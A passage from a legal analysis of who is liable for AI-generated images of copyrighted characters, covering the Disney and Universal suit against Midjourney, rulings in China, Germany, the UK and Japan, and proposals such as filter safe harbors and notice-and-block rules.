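Midjourney's alleged conduct is harder to call inducement than MiniMax's. Disney and Universal allege that Midjourney uses their characters to market its service, but Midjourney objects in its answer that the studios give no examples. They mostly describe the Explore page. Users asked for the pictures there, and if software posts them automatically, the page looks more like a record of what people make than an advertisement. The Reddit posts are even weaker evidence of inducement, because Midjourney didn't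 write them.

The studios have a better argument if Midjourney curates the page, since choosing a picture of Iron Man to attract subscribers would be much like MiniMax's advertising. They allege the curation only "on information and belief", meaning they believe it but don't claim firsthand knowledge. The displayed prompts also help the studios' argument a little, because a prompt printed under a picture works as an instruction for making another one.

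After *Cox*, the studios' letters and the missing filter by themselves only weakly support a contributory claim. Removing a working filter is an act rather than an omission, but it allows infringement without obviously encouraging it.

I think the motion is close. Kronstadt has to draw reasonable inferences in the studios' favor at this stage, so the allegations about the Explore page could be enough for the claim to survive the motion, even if they later proved too weak to win. If Midjourney won the motion, the direct and vicarious claims would remain.

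### The evidence each side wants

Midjourney has tried to find out how the studios use AI. It argued that if they are developing similar models, they have in effect conceded that the technology is transformative. On June 15, 2026, the court rejected this argument because fair use depends on what the defendant did with the works. The law professor Rebecca Tushnet (2026) summarizes the order in *Midjourney can't force Disney to disclose the prompts it used* and questions part of its reasoning, noting that the studios and Midjourney would be using the technology for the same purpose.

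The court did order the studios to produce some documents about consumer-facing AI images and videos of their characters, because these bear on market harm. The documents could help the studios, since a studio that sells AI-generated pictures of Elsa can argue that Midjourney competes with it directly. Grant (2026), in *Midjourney strikes back*, reported in July that Midjourney was still demanding details of the studios' internal use of AI, and Midjourney has asked a judge to reconsider the ruling.

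Midjourney also asked for every prompt that the studios' side had tried before suing, including those left out of the complaints. The court refused because a lawyer's preparation for a lawsuit is normally confidential. Tushnet objects that the ruling makes it harder to learn how difficult it was to get an infringing picture. The objection is reasonable, since one Yoda in two attempts is very different evidence from one in 500. The damage may be limited, however, because the court said that Midjourney could investigate the studios' prompts itself, and Midjourney presumably has the records.

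Ordinary subscribers' prompts should matter far more as evidence than the studios' own. According to the order, tens of millions of subscriber prompts are associated with the studios' works, and the parties were finalizing a method for sampling them. These prompts may be a small share of Midjourney's total use, but they account for a very large number of potentially infringing pictures. A good sample would show how often users ask for a character by name and how often they get one without asking. It might also show whether people who make such pictures keep paying for longer, which is the evidence a vicarious liability claim needs.

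Midjourney must hand over its training data too. On September 29, 2026, Magistrate Judge A. Joel Richlin approved an agreement covering all the images and videos used to train versions 4 through 8 of its models, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge approves a protocol under which Midjourney must copy all image* (2026). The studios' lawyers will control the cloud storage that holds the copies. The studios can search the copies directly for their films instead of inferring copying from the models' outputs. They can also look for signs that Midjourney deliberately collected film stills, which would strengthen the claim that it selected their characters.

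### How the Midjourney case could come out

Judge Kronstadt combined the Disney and Warner Bros. suits in November 2025, according to PacerMonitor's *Warner Bros Entertainment Inc et al v Midjourney, Inc*. Brooklyn Law School lists DC Comics among the plaintiffs in the Warner Bros. suit, so the combined case also covers DC's characters.

The outcome of the claims over outputs depends mostly on whether Midjourney or its users make the pictures. If Midjourney does, the studios hardly need their secondary liability claims, and fair use becomes Midjourney's main defense.

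If users make the pictures and Midjourney wins its *Cox* motion, the studios would have to rely on the vicarious claim for most of the pictures, and that claim would probably depend on whether their characters attract paying subscribers. The studios also claim that Midjourney infringed by copying their works for training and by displaying infringing pictures on its Explore page. Neither of these claims depends on who makes the pictures, though Midjourney may have a defense to the Explore page claim if software posts them automatically.

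A decision on these questions looks unlikely before 2027. In the joint report, Disney and Universal proposed December 21, 2026, as the last day to file motions, and Midjourney proposed March 29, 2027. The order about training data came only 12 weeks before the earlier date.

Disputes over AI characters can also end without a trial. Disney sent a cease-and-desist letter to Character.AI, a service where people chat with AI characters. By October 2026, Character.AI was bankrupt and Disney was bidding for parts of it, according to The A.V. Club's *Disney bidding on scraps of bankrupt AI company*.

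## How courts outside the United States assign liability

Courts in China and Germany have already ruled on whether the user or the provider makes an AI output, a question American courts have yet to decide. Their decisions don't bind American judges, but they matter to American companies because copyright law is territorial. A provider that offers its tool in Munich can be liable there even if the same outputs would be lawful in California.

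### China

Ultraman is a silver and red giant who has fought monsters on Japanese television since the 1960s. The Shanghai company that holds the Chinese license sued two AI services over him and won both cases on different grounds.

The first service, a website known as Tab, drew pictures from text prompts. KWM's *China's First Case on AIGC Output Infringement* reports that the prompt "Ultraman" returned a picture identical to an original, and that further prompts produced versions of him with long hair or in a cartoon style. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court held that the company behind Tab had infringed the rights to reproduce and adapt the character. *Intellectual Property 2026* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the court treated the company as a direct infringer because its system had generated the pictures autonomously in response to users' prompts.

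Tab's operator rented its model from another company instead of training one, and argued that China's 2023 rules on generative AI therefore didn't apply to it. The court disagreed, because the rules also cover companies that offer a service through someone else's model. But it refused to order the operator to delete Ultraman from the training data, because the operator had no training data.

The operator had also started to filter certain keywords, but at trial other words related to Ultraman still produced images of him. The court ordered the operator to keep filtering until no Ultraman-related prompt produced a substantially similar image. Disney and Universal are seeking a comparable order against Midjourney.

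Fault mattered only for damages. The court found that the operator had breached its duty of care by giving copyright owners no way to complain, not warning users to respect other people's rights, and not labeling its pictures as AI-generated. The missing label seems a poor reason to award damages to a copyright owner, because a label wouldn't have stopped any of the infringing pictures. The licensee had asked for 300,000 yuan, according to Bird & Bird's *Liability of AI Service Providers for Copyright Infringement*, and received 10,000, or about $1,400.

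In the second case, users supplied the character. A platform in Hangzhou let them upload pictures and train a LoRA, a small add-on that makes a general model draw one subject consistently. Some users trained and published Ultraman LoRAs, which others could then use to generate new pictures of him. The operator argued that it had supplied neither the pictures nor the prompts and that a safe harbor protected it.

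In September 2024 the Hangzhou Internet Court agreed that the operator was not a direct infringer and had no general duty to check uploads in advance. It still held the operator liable for assisting its users, because it should have known what they were doing. China IP Law Update's *Hangzhou Internet Court* summarizes the reasons:

- Ultraman is famous, and infringing pictures of him appeared on the platform's home page and in a category called "IP Works".
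- AI outputs are usually hard to predict, but a LoRA reproduces the same character reliably, so the operator could have foreseen the result.
- The operator earned membership fees and rewarded users for publishing their models.
- Its user agreement said that it would not review uploads. After the licensee sued, it blocked the Ultraman material, which showed that it could have done so earlier.

The court awarded 30,000 yuan (about $4,200), a tenth of what the licensee had sought, and ordered the operator to delete the infringing pictures and LoRAs. It declined to order the operator to delete everything related to Ultraman, because users might have lawful reasons to use the character, such as study or personal enjoyment, according to Mondaq. An appeal court upheld the judgment that December. CMS notes that the courts favored a more lenient standard for training than for outputs.

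This standard of care is much stricter than the American rule after *Cox*. A studio suing on the same facts in California would have to argue that the home page actively encouraged people to draw Ultraman.

A third case shows what a platform can do to avoid liability. A user of another AI service trained a LoRA on pictures of Medusa, a character in the animated series *Battle Through the Heavens*, and published it. In November 2025 a district court in Shanghai held the user directly liable, but not the platform. Hogan Lovells' *A Cultural Co., Ltd. v. A AI Company* reports that the platform had warned its users, set up a complaint and review system, promptly removed the infringing models and updated its screening. The user had to pay 50,000 yuan, or about $7,000 (OECD, *Shanghai Court Rules User Liable for AI-Generated Copyright Infringement*, 2025), which is more than either Ultraman defendant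 paid.

The Shanghai court also disagreed with the Guangzhou court about adaptation. The Guangzhou court treated the altered pictures of Ultraman as unauthorized derivative works, but the Shanghai court found no adaptation because the user had contributed too little creativity for the AI pictures to count as works. This did not change the outcome, since the user had also reproduced Medusa and put her online.

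Ma, Xu and Wu (2026), in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*, write that the three courts agree that a platform is not a direct infringer when users upload the data and write the prompts. That describes Hangzhou and Shanghai well, but in Guangzhou nobody uploaded anything and the court held the provider directly liable. The source of the character may better reconcile the cases. If the model can already generate Darth Vader without an upload, the provider is more likely to be the infringer. If a user uploads him, the user is more likely to be the infringer, and the provider's liability depends on its precautions. Three cases are a thin basis for a rule, though, and Tab's operator could reasonably argue that it, like its users, hadn't put Ultraman into the model.

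### Germany

German courts have not yet ruled on an AI-generated character, but a court in Munich has twice rejected the argument that users are responsible for AI outputs. GEMA, a society that collects royalties for composers and lyricists, brought both suits.

The first case was against OpenAI, whose ChatGPT had reproduced large parts of nine German song lyrics in response to simple questions. OpenAI argued that the users who asked were responsible. On November 11, 2025, the court ruled mostly for GEMA. "The defendants, not the users, are responsible for this," it said in a statement quoted by Euronews (2025). Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025) explains that OpenAI had chosen the training data, was responsible for the models' design, and operated the models, which had generated the specific content. OpenAI appealed, and the case is now before the Munich Higher Regional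 Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

In the second ruling, which explains the reasoning more fully, Munich Regional Court I (2026) held in July 2026 that the music generator Suno had itself made the copies that GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted it to produce. They had entered a song's title, its style and its complete lyrics, and Suno supplied a melody close to the original. They entered the same prompt four times for "Mambo No. 5" and 176 times for the pop song "Atemlos durch die Nacht", then chose the clearest copies as evidence.

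Under German law, the maker of a copy is the person who technically carries out the copying. The court found that this was Suno because it controlled the process by selecting the songs for training, designing the model and running it. A user doesn't become the copier merely by starting the process with a prompt. Suno compared itself to an internet radio recorder, where German courts treat the customer as the one who copies, but the court answered that a model isn't a recording device.

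The Munich decision is close to the opposite of *Cartoon Network*, but the two are compatible because Cablevision's customers picked an existing program, whereas GEMA's staff didn't specify a melody. An American judge could therefore use the Munich court's reasoning to hold Midjourney directly liable without rejecting *Cartoon Network*.

Suno's best objection was probably that a tool that copies a melody once in 176 tries doesn't look much like a copying machine. The court replied that repeating an identical prompt doesn't steer the model, since the probabilities stay the same each time. It also noted that the service had more than two million visitors in a single month, so even rare copies could reach many people.

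The Munich court repeatedly stressed that GEMA's prompts were simple and open-ended. It suggested that the result might differ if a user deliberately steered the output by repeatedly changing the instructions. The words "Darth Vader" give the model less material than a song's full lyrics would, so the court seems unlikely to treat a user who types only those words as the maker of the output. It might do so if the user uploads a picture of Vader and corrects the result twenty times.

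Suno also couldn't rely on the European Union's safe harbor for hosting services, because that protection doesn't cover a company's own content. The Munich court applied American law to the copies Suno had made while training in the United States. It rejected Suno's fair use defense because the outputs were so similar to the songs. The judgment is not yet final, according to CMS.

Both rulings concern songs that the court found the models had memorized. Memorization would be harder to prove for a character in a new pose. The court's reasoning about outputs should be easier to extend to characters, because it depends on who determined the content.

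### The European Union

The European Union's highest court may soon answer the question for all member states. In *Like Company v. Google* (C-250/25), a Hungarian publisher sued Google over a chatbot's answer about one of its articles. The Hungarian court asked the EU court, among other things, whether the provider reproduces an article when its chatbot displays part of it in response to a user's instruction.

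Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that an adviser to the court suggested in November 2026 that Google could be liable when its Gemini chatbot gives infringing answers. The court often follows such opinions but doesn't have to, and it apparently hasn't ruled yet. The court's interpretation will also bind the Munich appeal court. The European Audiovisual Observatory notes that the judges in the OpenAI case had already referred to the Hungarian case. A ruling about news articles would still leave room for argument over new pictures.

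The EU also asks developers to reduce infringing outputs, regardless of who is liable for them. Its AI Act requires companies that supply general-purpose AI models to have a policy for complying with copyright law, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, offers one way to show compliance. Companies that sign the code's copyright chapter promise to use appropriate and proportionate technical safeguards against outputs that unlawfully reproduce training content, even if another company runs the service that users see. They also promise to forbid infringing uses in their terms and to accept complaints from copyright owners.

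Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code also has gaps in how it covers characters. It is aimed at companies that develop models, so a company whose design app uses another company's model makes no promises under it. A developer could also argue that an image of Darth Vader on a beach doesn't "reproduce" any particular training picture. Breaking a promise in the code isn't automatically copyright infringement, but a copyright owner could cite it as evidence that the company knew what safeguards were possible.

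### The United Kingdom

*Getty Images v. Stability AI* did not settle who is liable for AI outputs in the United Kingdom, although it was expected to. Near the end of the trial, Getty, which licenses photographs, gave up its claims about Stable Diffusion's training and outputs. The judge, Joanna Smith, later wanted her order to record that Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could suggest she had decided them (High Court of Justice's *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd* (2025)).

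The remaining claim concerned the model itself. British law forbids importing an article that the importer knows, or has reason to believe, is an "infringing copy". Getty argued that Stable Diffusion was one, even though its developer had trained it abroad. In November 2025 Smith accepted that such an article can be intangible, like a file in the cloud, but held that it must at some point have contained a copy, and found that the model never had. The model occupied 3.44 gigabytes, while the training dataset took up about 220 terabytes, and Getty had no evidence that the model had memorized any of Getty's photographs.

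The Munich court had evidence that Getty lacked, because ChatGPT's outputs contained the lyrics. Taylor Wessing therefore sees the two rulings as compatible in approach and thinks they differ mainly because of the evidence. On that view, whether a model contains copies may depend on the model and the work.

Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the point was new and reasonable lawyers could disagree about it. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the Court of Appeal was about to hear the case. The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. If Getty wins, a company could infringe British copyright by importing a model, even if no British user prompted it for a protected picture.

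Smith did decide who was responsible for outputs under trademark law. Some early versions of Stable Diffusion had produced pictures with Getty's watermark. According to Mondaq, she held Stability responsible, not the user who typed the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data. The finding covered only limited circumstances, and she refused Stability permission to appeal it. Although this was a trademark ruling, a studio could use the same reasoning in a copyright case.

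Studios could also argue that a provider authorizes its users' infringement. Clifford Chance's *AI and copyright* says that no court has yet addressed this for AI. It notes that makers of twin-deck tape recorders, such as Amstrad, typically escaped liability, while operators of file-sharing sites didn't. It says the result for AI will likely depend on how much control a provider keeps and whether it uses filters. That would put hosted generators at more risk than downloadable models.

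### Japan

Japan comes closest to having a written test, in 2024 guidance from the Agency for Cultural Affairs, which is responsible for copyright policy. By default, the guidance treats the user who generates an infringing picture as the infringer, which fits the prosecutions of people who sold AI-made anime posters. But it says a provider can also count as the infringer, and that this is more likely if the tool often produces infringing outputs, or if the provider knows that it probably will and does nothing. It is less likely if the provider takes measures to prevent such outputs. A provider is also unlikely to be responsible if its tool rarely produces infringing outputs and a user deliberately gets it to produce one.

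Under this guidance, a provider whose tool draws Vader on request and has no filter would probably infringe. A provider that blocks his name and checks the tool's pictures would have a good defense if a user got around the filter. That seems fairer than an American rule under which precautions don't affect who is treated as having made the copy. It is also less predictable, because the guidance sets no threshold for how often a tool can copy a character before its provider is liable. No court appears to have applied the guidance to a generator.

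Japanese courts can treat a company as the one making copies even when its customers give the commands. In a 2011 case about a service called Rokuraku II, a company kept video recorders in Japan so that customers living abroad could order recordings of Japanese television. The Supreme Court held that the company could be the one making the copies because it received the broadcasts and fed them into the machines, and without that step there would have been nothing to record. The Second Circuit had reached the opposite result on similar facts in *Cartoon Network*. A studio could argue in a Japanese court that training a model on Darth Vader is just as necessary to generating a picture of him.

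The main Japanese dispute over AI copies of characters hasn't reached a court. Users of Sora 2 quickly made videos of well-known anime and game characters. OpenAI at first expected owners to object if they didn't want their characters to appear. A Japanese minister asked the company to avoid infringement and called manga and anime irreplaceable treasures. In October 2025 CODA, an anti-piracy group whose members include Studio Ghibli and Bandai Namco, asked OpenAI to stop training on its members' works without permission. It argued that Japanese law generally requires prior permission, so a company can't escape liability by honoring objections later.

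CODA's argument is strong for outputs but weaker for training, because Japanese law allows companies to copy works for data analysis without permission, as long as the purpose isn't to enjoy the works' expression and the copying doesn't unreasonably harm the owners. CODA tried to address this by saying that training may infringe when the tool then reproduces particular works. OpenAI said that October that it would give owners more control over whether their characters could appear. No lawsuit over Sora appears to have followed in Japan.

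### Whether the character is protected, and pastiche

A provider or user is liable only if the law protects the character, and countries differ on that as well. In *Shazam v. Only Fools* (2022), a London court held for the first time in the United Kingdom that a character can be a copyright work in its own right. The defendants ran a dinner show in which actors played Del Boy, a market trader in the BBC comedy *Only Fools and Horses*, and his family. The judge asked whether Del Boy was his writer's own intellectual creation and whether people could identify him clearly and objectively. Del Boy met both requirements because of his sales patter, bad French, constant optimism, shady schemes and sacrifices for his brother. For a character who exists only in writing, this test seems easier to meet than the Ninth Circuit's.

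In 1997 Japan's Supreme Court took the opposite position in principle, in a case about neckties bearing a picture of Popeye. It held that a character is an abstract idea and that copyright protects only the comic strips that depict it. But the owner doesn't have to identify which panel the defendant copied, as long as the picture has the features by which readers recognize Popeye. For drawn characters, the result is therefore much the same as in the United States. The difference matters more for a character who has appeared only in a novel, because the author has no drawing to compare with an AI picture. The court also held that the copyright in later strips covers only what they add, as the Seventh Circuit later did for Sherlock Holmes, and the copyright in Popeye's first strip had expired.

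European users have a defense for pastiche that Americans lack. In 2026 the EU's Court of Justice defined the term in *Pelham*, a dispute that began when a hip-hop producer looped two seconds of a Kraftwerk track. The court held that the exception covers only works that recall an existing work, are noticeably different from it, and engage in a recognizable artistic dialogue with it. That dialogue can be a tribute, an open imitation of the work's style, or criticism.

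This may protect some affectionate fan art that would be hard to defend as parody in the United States. It probably wouldn't protect an ordinary picture of Elsa on a skateboard, which uses her without engaging with or commenting on *Frozen*. Similarly, the dinner show's pastiche defense failed in London because the show mostly put the existing characters in a new setting. A court that treats the provider as the maker would also have to decide whether the provider can rely on a dialogue that only the user intended.

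The table shows who is responsible for the output, except in the British case, where the copyright claim that reached judgment concerned the model.

| Country | Responsible party | Reason | Status, early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China, Guangzhou (Ultraman) | Provider, directly | Its system generated the character from a text prompt | Judgment of February 2024 |
| China, Hangzhou (Ultraman) | Provider, for assisting users | It should have known about users' infringing LoRAs and took too few precautions | Upheld on appeal, December 2024 |
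| China, Shanghai (Medusa) | User | The user trained and published the LoRA; the platform had met its duty of care | In effect |
| Germany (OpenAI and Suno) | Provider | The model, not a simple prompt, determined the content | OpenAI's appeal pending; Suno judgment not final |
| European Union (*Like Company*) | Possibly the provider | An adviser to the court suggested that Google could be liable | No ruling yet |
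| United Kingdom (Getty) | Nobody, for copyright in the model | The model never contained a copy; the court did not decide who is liable for outputs | Appeal due for hearing in November 2026; no known decision |
| Japan | User; sometimes the provider too | Depends on how often the tool infringes, what the provider knows and its precautions | Nonbinding guidance; no known ruling on a generator |

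## Who should bear liability

Congress could decide by statute who is liable for a generated picture of Darth Vader. Few people argue that someone who sells shirts printed with the picture should escape liability for them. People disagree about liability for the picture itself, and about whether the company that runs the tool should have to prevent it from being generated.

### The case for making users liable

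Only the user knows what a picture is for. The same image of Darth Vader can mock a senator, amuse a friend or decorate a shirt, and the provider may see the same prompt each time. If the provider can be sued over every infringing picture but only risks annoying a customer by refusing a parody, it will refuse a lot of lawful work. Making the user liable lets the person who knows the picture's purpose decide whether to make it.

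The White House takes a similar view of AI in general. In March 2026 it sent Congress a policy framework recommending that states should not penalize AI developers for a third party's unlawful conduct involving their models, according to DLA Piper's *White House releases the National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). This wouldn't help Midjourney against Disney, because the recommendation is about state law and copyright is federal. The framework also calls for protecting creators from infringing outputs, according to Giella's *How the next Congress will tackle AI copyright questions* (2026).

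The main objection to making only users liable is that owners could rarely enforce the rule, since suing users one at a time would usually cost more than it recovered. Users would also be liable when they asked for an archaeologist and got Indiana Jones. The user's private knowledge matters only when the purpose could make the picture lawful, so a provider doesn't need to know much about someone who asks for "Yoda T-shirt design, print ready".

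### The case for making providers liable

The provider's system supplies Vader's mask and cape, and the provider earns money from running that system. The provider can also prevent copying more cheaply than anyone else, because it can add a name to a filter once, whereas an owner would have to find and pursue each user. Legal economists often favor putting liability on whoever can avoid a harm at the lowest cost, because that party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm.

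Matthew Sag, who named the Snoopy problem, told Fortune (2025) that AI companies must either filter prompts and outputs aggressively or make deals with the copyright owners. Supporters of provider liability think companies should face this choice.

The argument for strict provider liability is weaker for obscure characters. A provider can easily block Elsa, but nobody has a complete list of protected characters, and the provider has no practical way to recognize the heroine of a webcomic with 300 readers. Strict liability would also favor large companies, which can afford filters, lawyers and licenses, over small design apps that pay to use another company's model.

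It might also drive users to models they can download and run at home, where nobody can check the output. The law already slightly favors releasing such models, because a company risks vicarious liability if it keeps control of its tool but mostly avoids that risk if it publishes the model and gives up control. It makes little sense to reward a company for giving up the means to stop infringement.

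### Dividing liability

Liability could depend on who introduced the character. A user who named or uploaded Vader would be liable, while the provider would be liable if its model drew Indiana Jones when asked for a generic archaeologist. Most people would probably find this fair, and it roughly matches the Chinese rulings. It would also give providers a reason to fix accidental copying, which users can't do. But someone would have to decide whether a user who asked for "a yellow helper in goggles" introduced a Minion, and the provider's logs record only what the user typed.

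Another way to assign liability is to ask whether the provider had reasonable filters, as Japan's guidance does in part. The provider would be liable for pictures that reasonable filters would have stopped, and the user for the rest. This requires a court or regulator to decide what is reasonable, and the answer may change every few months.

These two approaches lead to opposite results in the most common cases. A request for Vader by name is the easiest kind to block, so a provider without a filter would be liable under the second approach but not the first. Accidental copies of Indiana Jones are much harder to prevent. A careful provider would be liable for them under the first approach but might not be under the second.

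A statute could combine the two:

| Who introduced the character | Provider had reasonable filters | Provider had no reasonable filters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| User | User liable | Both liable |
| Model | Provider must stop further copies but owes no damages | Provider liable |

Anyone who published or sold the picture would still be liable for doing so. The statute would also have to divide the damages when the provider and the user are both liable. Otherwise the copyright owner could collect everything from the provider, as joint liability now allows, and the user would pay nothing.

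Under this compromise, owners would receive nothing for the picture itself when a good filter fails and the model introduced the character. That seems acceptable because one unpublished picture does little damage, but an owner could fairly object that being careful has never excused copyright infringement.

### An invented example of a filter

Whether a filter is worth having depends on how much harm its mistakes do. The following numbers are invented to show how the calculation works.

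Suppose a provider receives 1,000,000 requests, and 20,000 of them would produce a picture of a protected character. Of those pictures, 15,000 would infringe and 5,000 would be lawful, for example as parody. The other 980,000 requests are all lawful. A filter blocks 95% of both the infringing and the lawful character pictures, and 1% of the other requests.

| Type of request | Total | Stopped | Allowed |
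| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infringing character pictures | 15,000 | 14,250 | 750 |
| Lawful character pictures | 5,000 | 4,750 | 250 |
| Everything else | 980,000 | 9,800 | 970,200 |

The filter stops 14,250 infringing pictures and 14,550 lawful ones, so slightly more than half of its refusals are mistakes. The share is this high even with a 1% error rate because there are 49 times as many ordinary requests as character requests.

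If an infringing picture does as much harm as a wrongful refusal, the filter does slightly more harm than good. It is worth having once an infringing picture does about 2% more harm than a wrongful refusal (14,550 ÷ 14,250 ≈ 1.02). Different values change the result a great deal:

| Harm per infringing picture | Harm per wrongful refusal | Harm the filter prevents | Harm the filter causes | Net effect |
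| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $1 | $1 | $14,250 | $14,550 | $300 worse |
| $1 | $0.10 | $14,250 | $1,455 | $12,795 better |
| $0.10 | $1 | $1,425 | $14,550 | $13,125 worse |

A studio would probably choose the second row, arguing that each infringing picture costs it a license fee, while a person whose landscape the filter refuses can reword the prompt. Somebody who cares most about free expression would choose the third row, because few private users would have paid for a license, and a refused satirist may have no other way to make the picture.

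The refusals also differ in how much harm they do. Suppose an infringing picture does $1 of harm and refusing an ordinary request does only 5 cents. The 9,800 ordinary refusals do $490 of harm in total. The filter is still worth having unless refusing a lawful character picture does more than about $2.90 of harm. Refusing a private joke about Homer Simpson seems to do less harm than that, but refusing political satire seems to do more.

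#### What the provider would do

The provider would decide whether to install the filter based on its own costs. Suppose it must pay $1 for every infringing picture and loses 10 cents of goodwill for every refusal, while each wrongful refusal does $2 of harm to users. The provider would install the filter, because it would save $14,250 in damages and lose only $1,455 in goodwill over the wrongful refusals. But the filter would do $29,100 of harm to users, about twice the harm it prevented. With no liability, the provider would save nothing by filtering, so it would leave the filter out even where the filter would do far more good than harm.

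The provider may also improve the wrong part of the filter. Raising the share of character pictures it stops from 95% to 99% would block 600 more infringing pictures and 200 more lawful ones. Cutting the share of ordinary requests it blocks by mistake from 1% to 0.1% would let through 8,820 more lawful pictures. A provider that pays only for infringing pictures has a strong reason to make the first improvement and much less reason to make the second.

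American statutory damages complicate this because courts award them per work. The 750 infringing pictures that get past the filter could come from as many films as the original 15,000, in which case the filter wouldn't lower the minimum award. In CircleID's *No Safe Harbor*, the lawyer Philip Corwin argues that any new law on online infringement should deal with statutory damages first. He suspects the $1 billion verdict against Cox influenced the Supreme Court's decision to reverse it. A smaller award that depended on how many infringing pictures a filter let through would give providers a better reason to filter well.

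### Proposals for a new law

#### A safe harbor for filtering

Congress could protect AI providers from damages if they used adequate filters, answered copyright owners' complaints and let users challenge refusals. This safe harbor would cover pictures that the provider's own system generates, unlike the existing one, which depends mainly on removing stored material. Providers would know what they had to do, and owners would face fewer infringing pictures without having to sue.

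However, a safe harbor attracts companies only if they risk liability outside it, and *Cox* has removed much of that risk. A filtering safe harbor would therefore depend on the threat of direct or vicarious claims. A fixed list of required measures would also go out of date, so Congress would need to let an agency revise it.

The safe harbor should also limit wrongful refusals, because providers could otherwise qualify by blocking far too much. A provider could qualify only if its filter passed a test that included parodies, public-domain characters and ordinary requests.

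#### Notice and block

Under a notice-and-block rule, an owner would send the provider reference pictures of a character, and the provider would have to stop its tool from producing that character for any user. Unlike a takedown notice, the rule would also cover new pictures. It would help the author of an obscure webcomic, who can identify her heroine even though the provider can't.

Owners might claim too much in their notices. Innocent *City of Heroes* players lost their characters because of Marvel's notices, and providers would receive far more notices than NCSoft did. CircleID reports that Google alone processed more than 3.5 billion takedown notices in 2025. A good rule would require the owner to state which version of a character is protected and when its copyright expires. Disney's notice about Mickey Mouse, for example, would have to leave out his 1928 design.

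Congress is considering something similar for real people. The NO FAKES Act of 2026 would let people demand the removal of unauthorized digital replicas of their voice or appearance, according to Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026). It would also allow counter-notices and penalize false claims. In June, the Senate Judiciary Committee advanced a bill on removing unlicensed deepfakes, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). A bill protecting fictional characters could borrow these procedures, but it would also have to cover pictures nobody has generated yet.

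#### A test from product liability

When a ladder collapses, a court may ask whether the manufacturer could reasonably have designed it more safely. The copyright scholars Peter Menell and David Nimmer proposed a similar test for technology that people use to infringe:

1. Was a different design feasible when the company released the product?
2. Would that design have prevented enough infringement to justify any loss of usefulness?

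They thought Sony would still have won the Betamax case, because the feasible changes to the recorder would have hurt legitimate users and done little for copyright owners.

For an AI service, the test would also have to cover how the company runs it. A court could ask whether the provider filtered prompts and outputs, tested those filters before release by trying to get around them, and closed the accounts of repeat infringers. Midjourney would probably do badly on this test when a user names a character, since it already blocks some prompts for nudity and its competitors block character names. It would have a better defense when a user asked for an archaeologist and the tool drew Indiana Jones, because no known method reliably stops such pictures without blocking lawful ones.

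The test can adapt as filters improve, but its results are hard to predict. Judges would have to decide, years later, what was feasible when the company released a model, and much of the evidence would be in the company's own files. Companies might hesitate to develop better filters if each improvement became the new legal minimum.

*Cox* is a larger obstacle, because lower courts can no longer base contributory liability on poor design alone. Congress would have to authorize such liability. It would also have to say whether the test replaced strict liability when a court found that the provider itself had made the picture. If strict liability still applied, a careful provider that passed the test could still be held liable as a direct infringer.

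#### Repairing secondary liability

The head of the Copyright Office, Shira Perlmutter, told a Senate subcommittee on May 12, 2026, that *Cox* had left "a bit of a hole in the law". Donaldson (2026), in *Can Congress Fill the Cox v. Sony-Sized Hole in Copyright Law?*, reports that Perlmutter suggested Congress could write contributory infringement into the Copyright Act or allow no-fault injunctions, which are court orders requiring a company that has done nothing wrong to stop infringement. She thought legislation on AI training might be premature.

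The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress could define what counts as materially contributing to infringement and how much a company must know to be liable. If Congress simply restored the old rule, a provider that ignored a studio's letters would again risk liability, but only for characters it had been told about. Complete Music Update (2026) expects copyright industries to support such a change and technology companies to oppose it.

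IPWatchdog's *The Register of Copyrights Is Wrong About Cox v. Sony* (2026) argues against a new law on the grounds that *Cox* did not end cooperation between internet providers and copyright owners. That argument is stronger for internet access than for image generators, because the company Cox could only sanction users effectively by cutting off a whole household, while an image provider can refuse a single picture.

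No-fault injunctions might work better for image generators than for the internet access providers that senators were mainly discussing. A court could order an image generator's provider to block images of Elsa without first deciding who made the earlier ones. The provider would pay no damages, so it would have less reason to block everything that looked remotely like a Disney character. But each order would protect only the copyright owner who asked for it. Small authors could seldom afford one, so a notice-and-block rule would suit them better.

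#### Bills in Congress

The AI copyright bills that the Congressional Research Service listed in November 2026 address training, not liability for outputs. The TRAIN Act, for instance, would let copyright owners subpoena records to find out whether a company had trained a model on their work. Those records could still help a webcomic author show that a model had access to her drawings.

The CREATOR Act, another bill introduced in 2026, deals with outputs but would protect visual artists' styles. It would do little for a studio complaining that a tool copies its characters. According to Steptoe, the bill would give artists the exclusive right to authorize commercial imitations of their style and would exempt online services that met certain conditions. Copyright does not protect style, so this would greatly expand artists' rights.

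Any bill that Congress doesn't pass by early January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to start again. CircleID put the chance of a response to *Cox* in an election year at close to zero. The next Congress could act, but Giella notes that it could leave these questions to the courts. Senator Thom Tillis warned at the May hearing that if Congress waits, courts may narrow the law in ways that Congress never intended.

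### Licensing as an alternative

A license lets an owner and a provider avoid arguing about who made the picture. On December 11, 2025, Disney agreed to let OpenAI use more than 200 animated and creature characters in its video generator Sora for three years, according to Bloomberg Law's *Disney Licenses Characters to OpenAI, Takes $1 Billion Stake* (2025). Disney also agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. The license excluded actors' likenesses and voices, so a video could show Woody from *Toy Story* but not use the voice of the actor who played him. Disney planned to show selected user videos on its streaming service, Disney+.

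The arrangement lasted about three months. In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it would close Sora, and the two companies began to wind down their partnership. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the deal consisted entirely of stock warrants (rights to buy shares), with no cash license fee, so it is little evidence of what a license for Elsa is worth. The deal still shows that a studio and a provider can agree on terms, and Sora's closure is not evidence that licensing failed.

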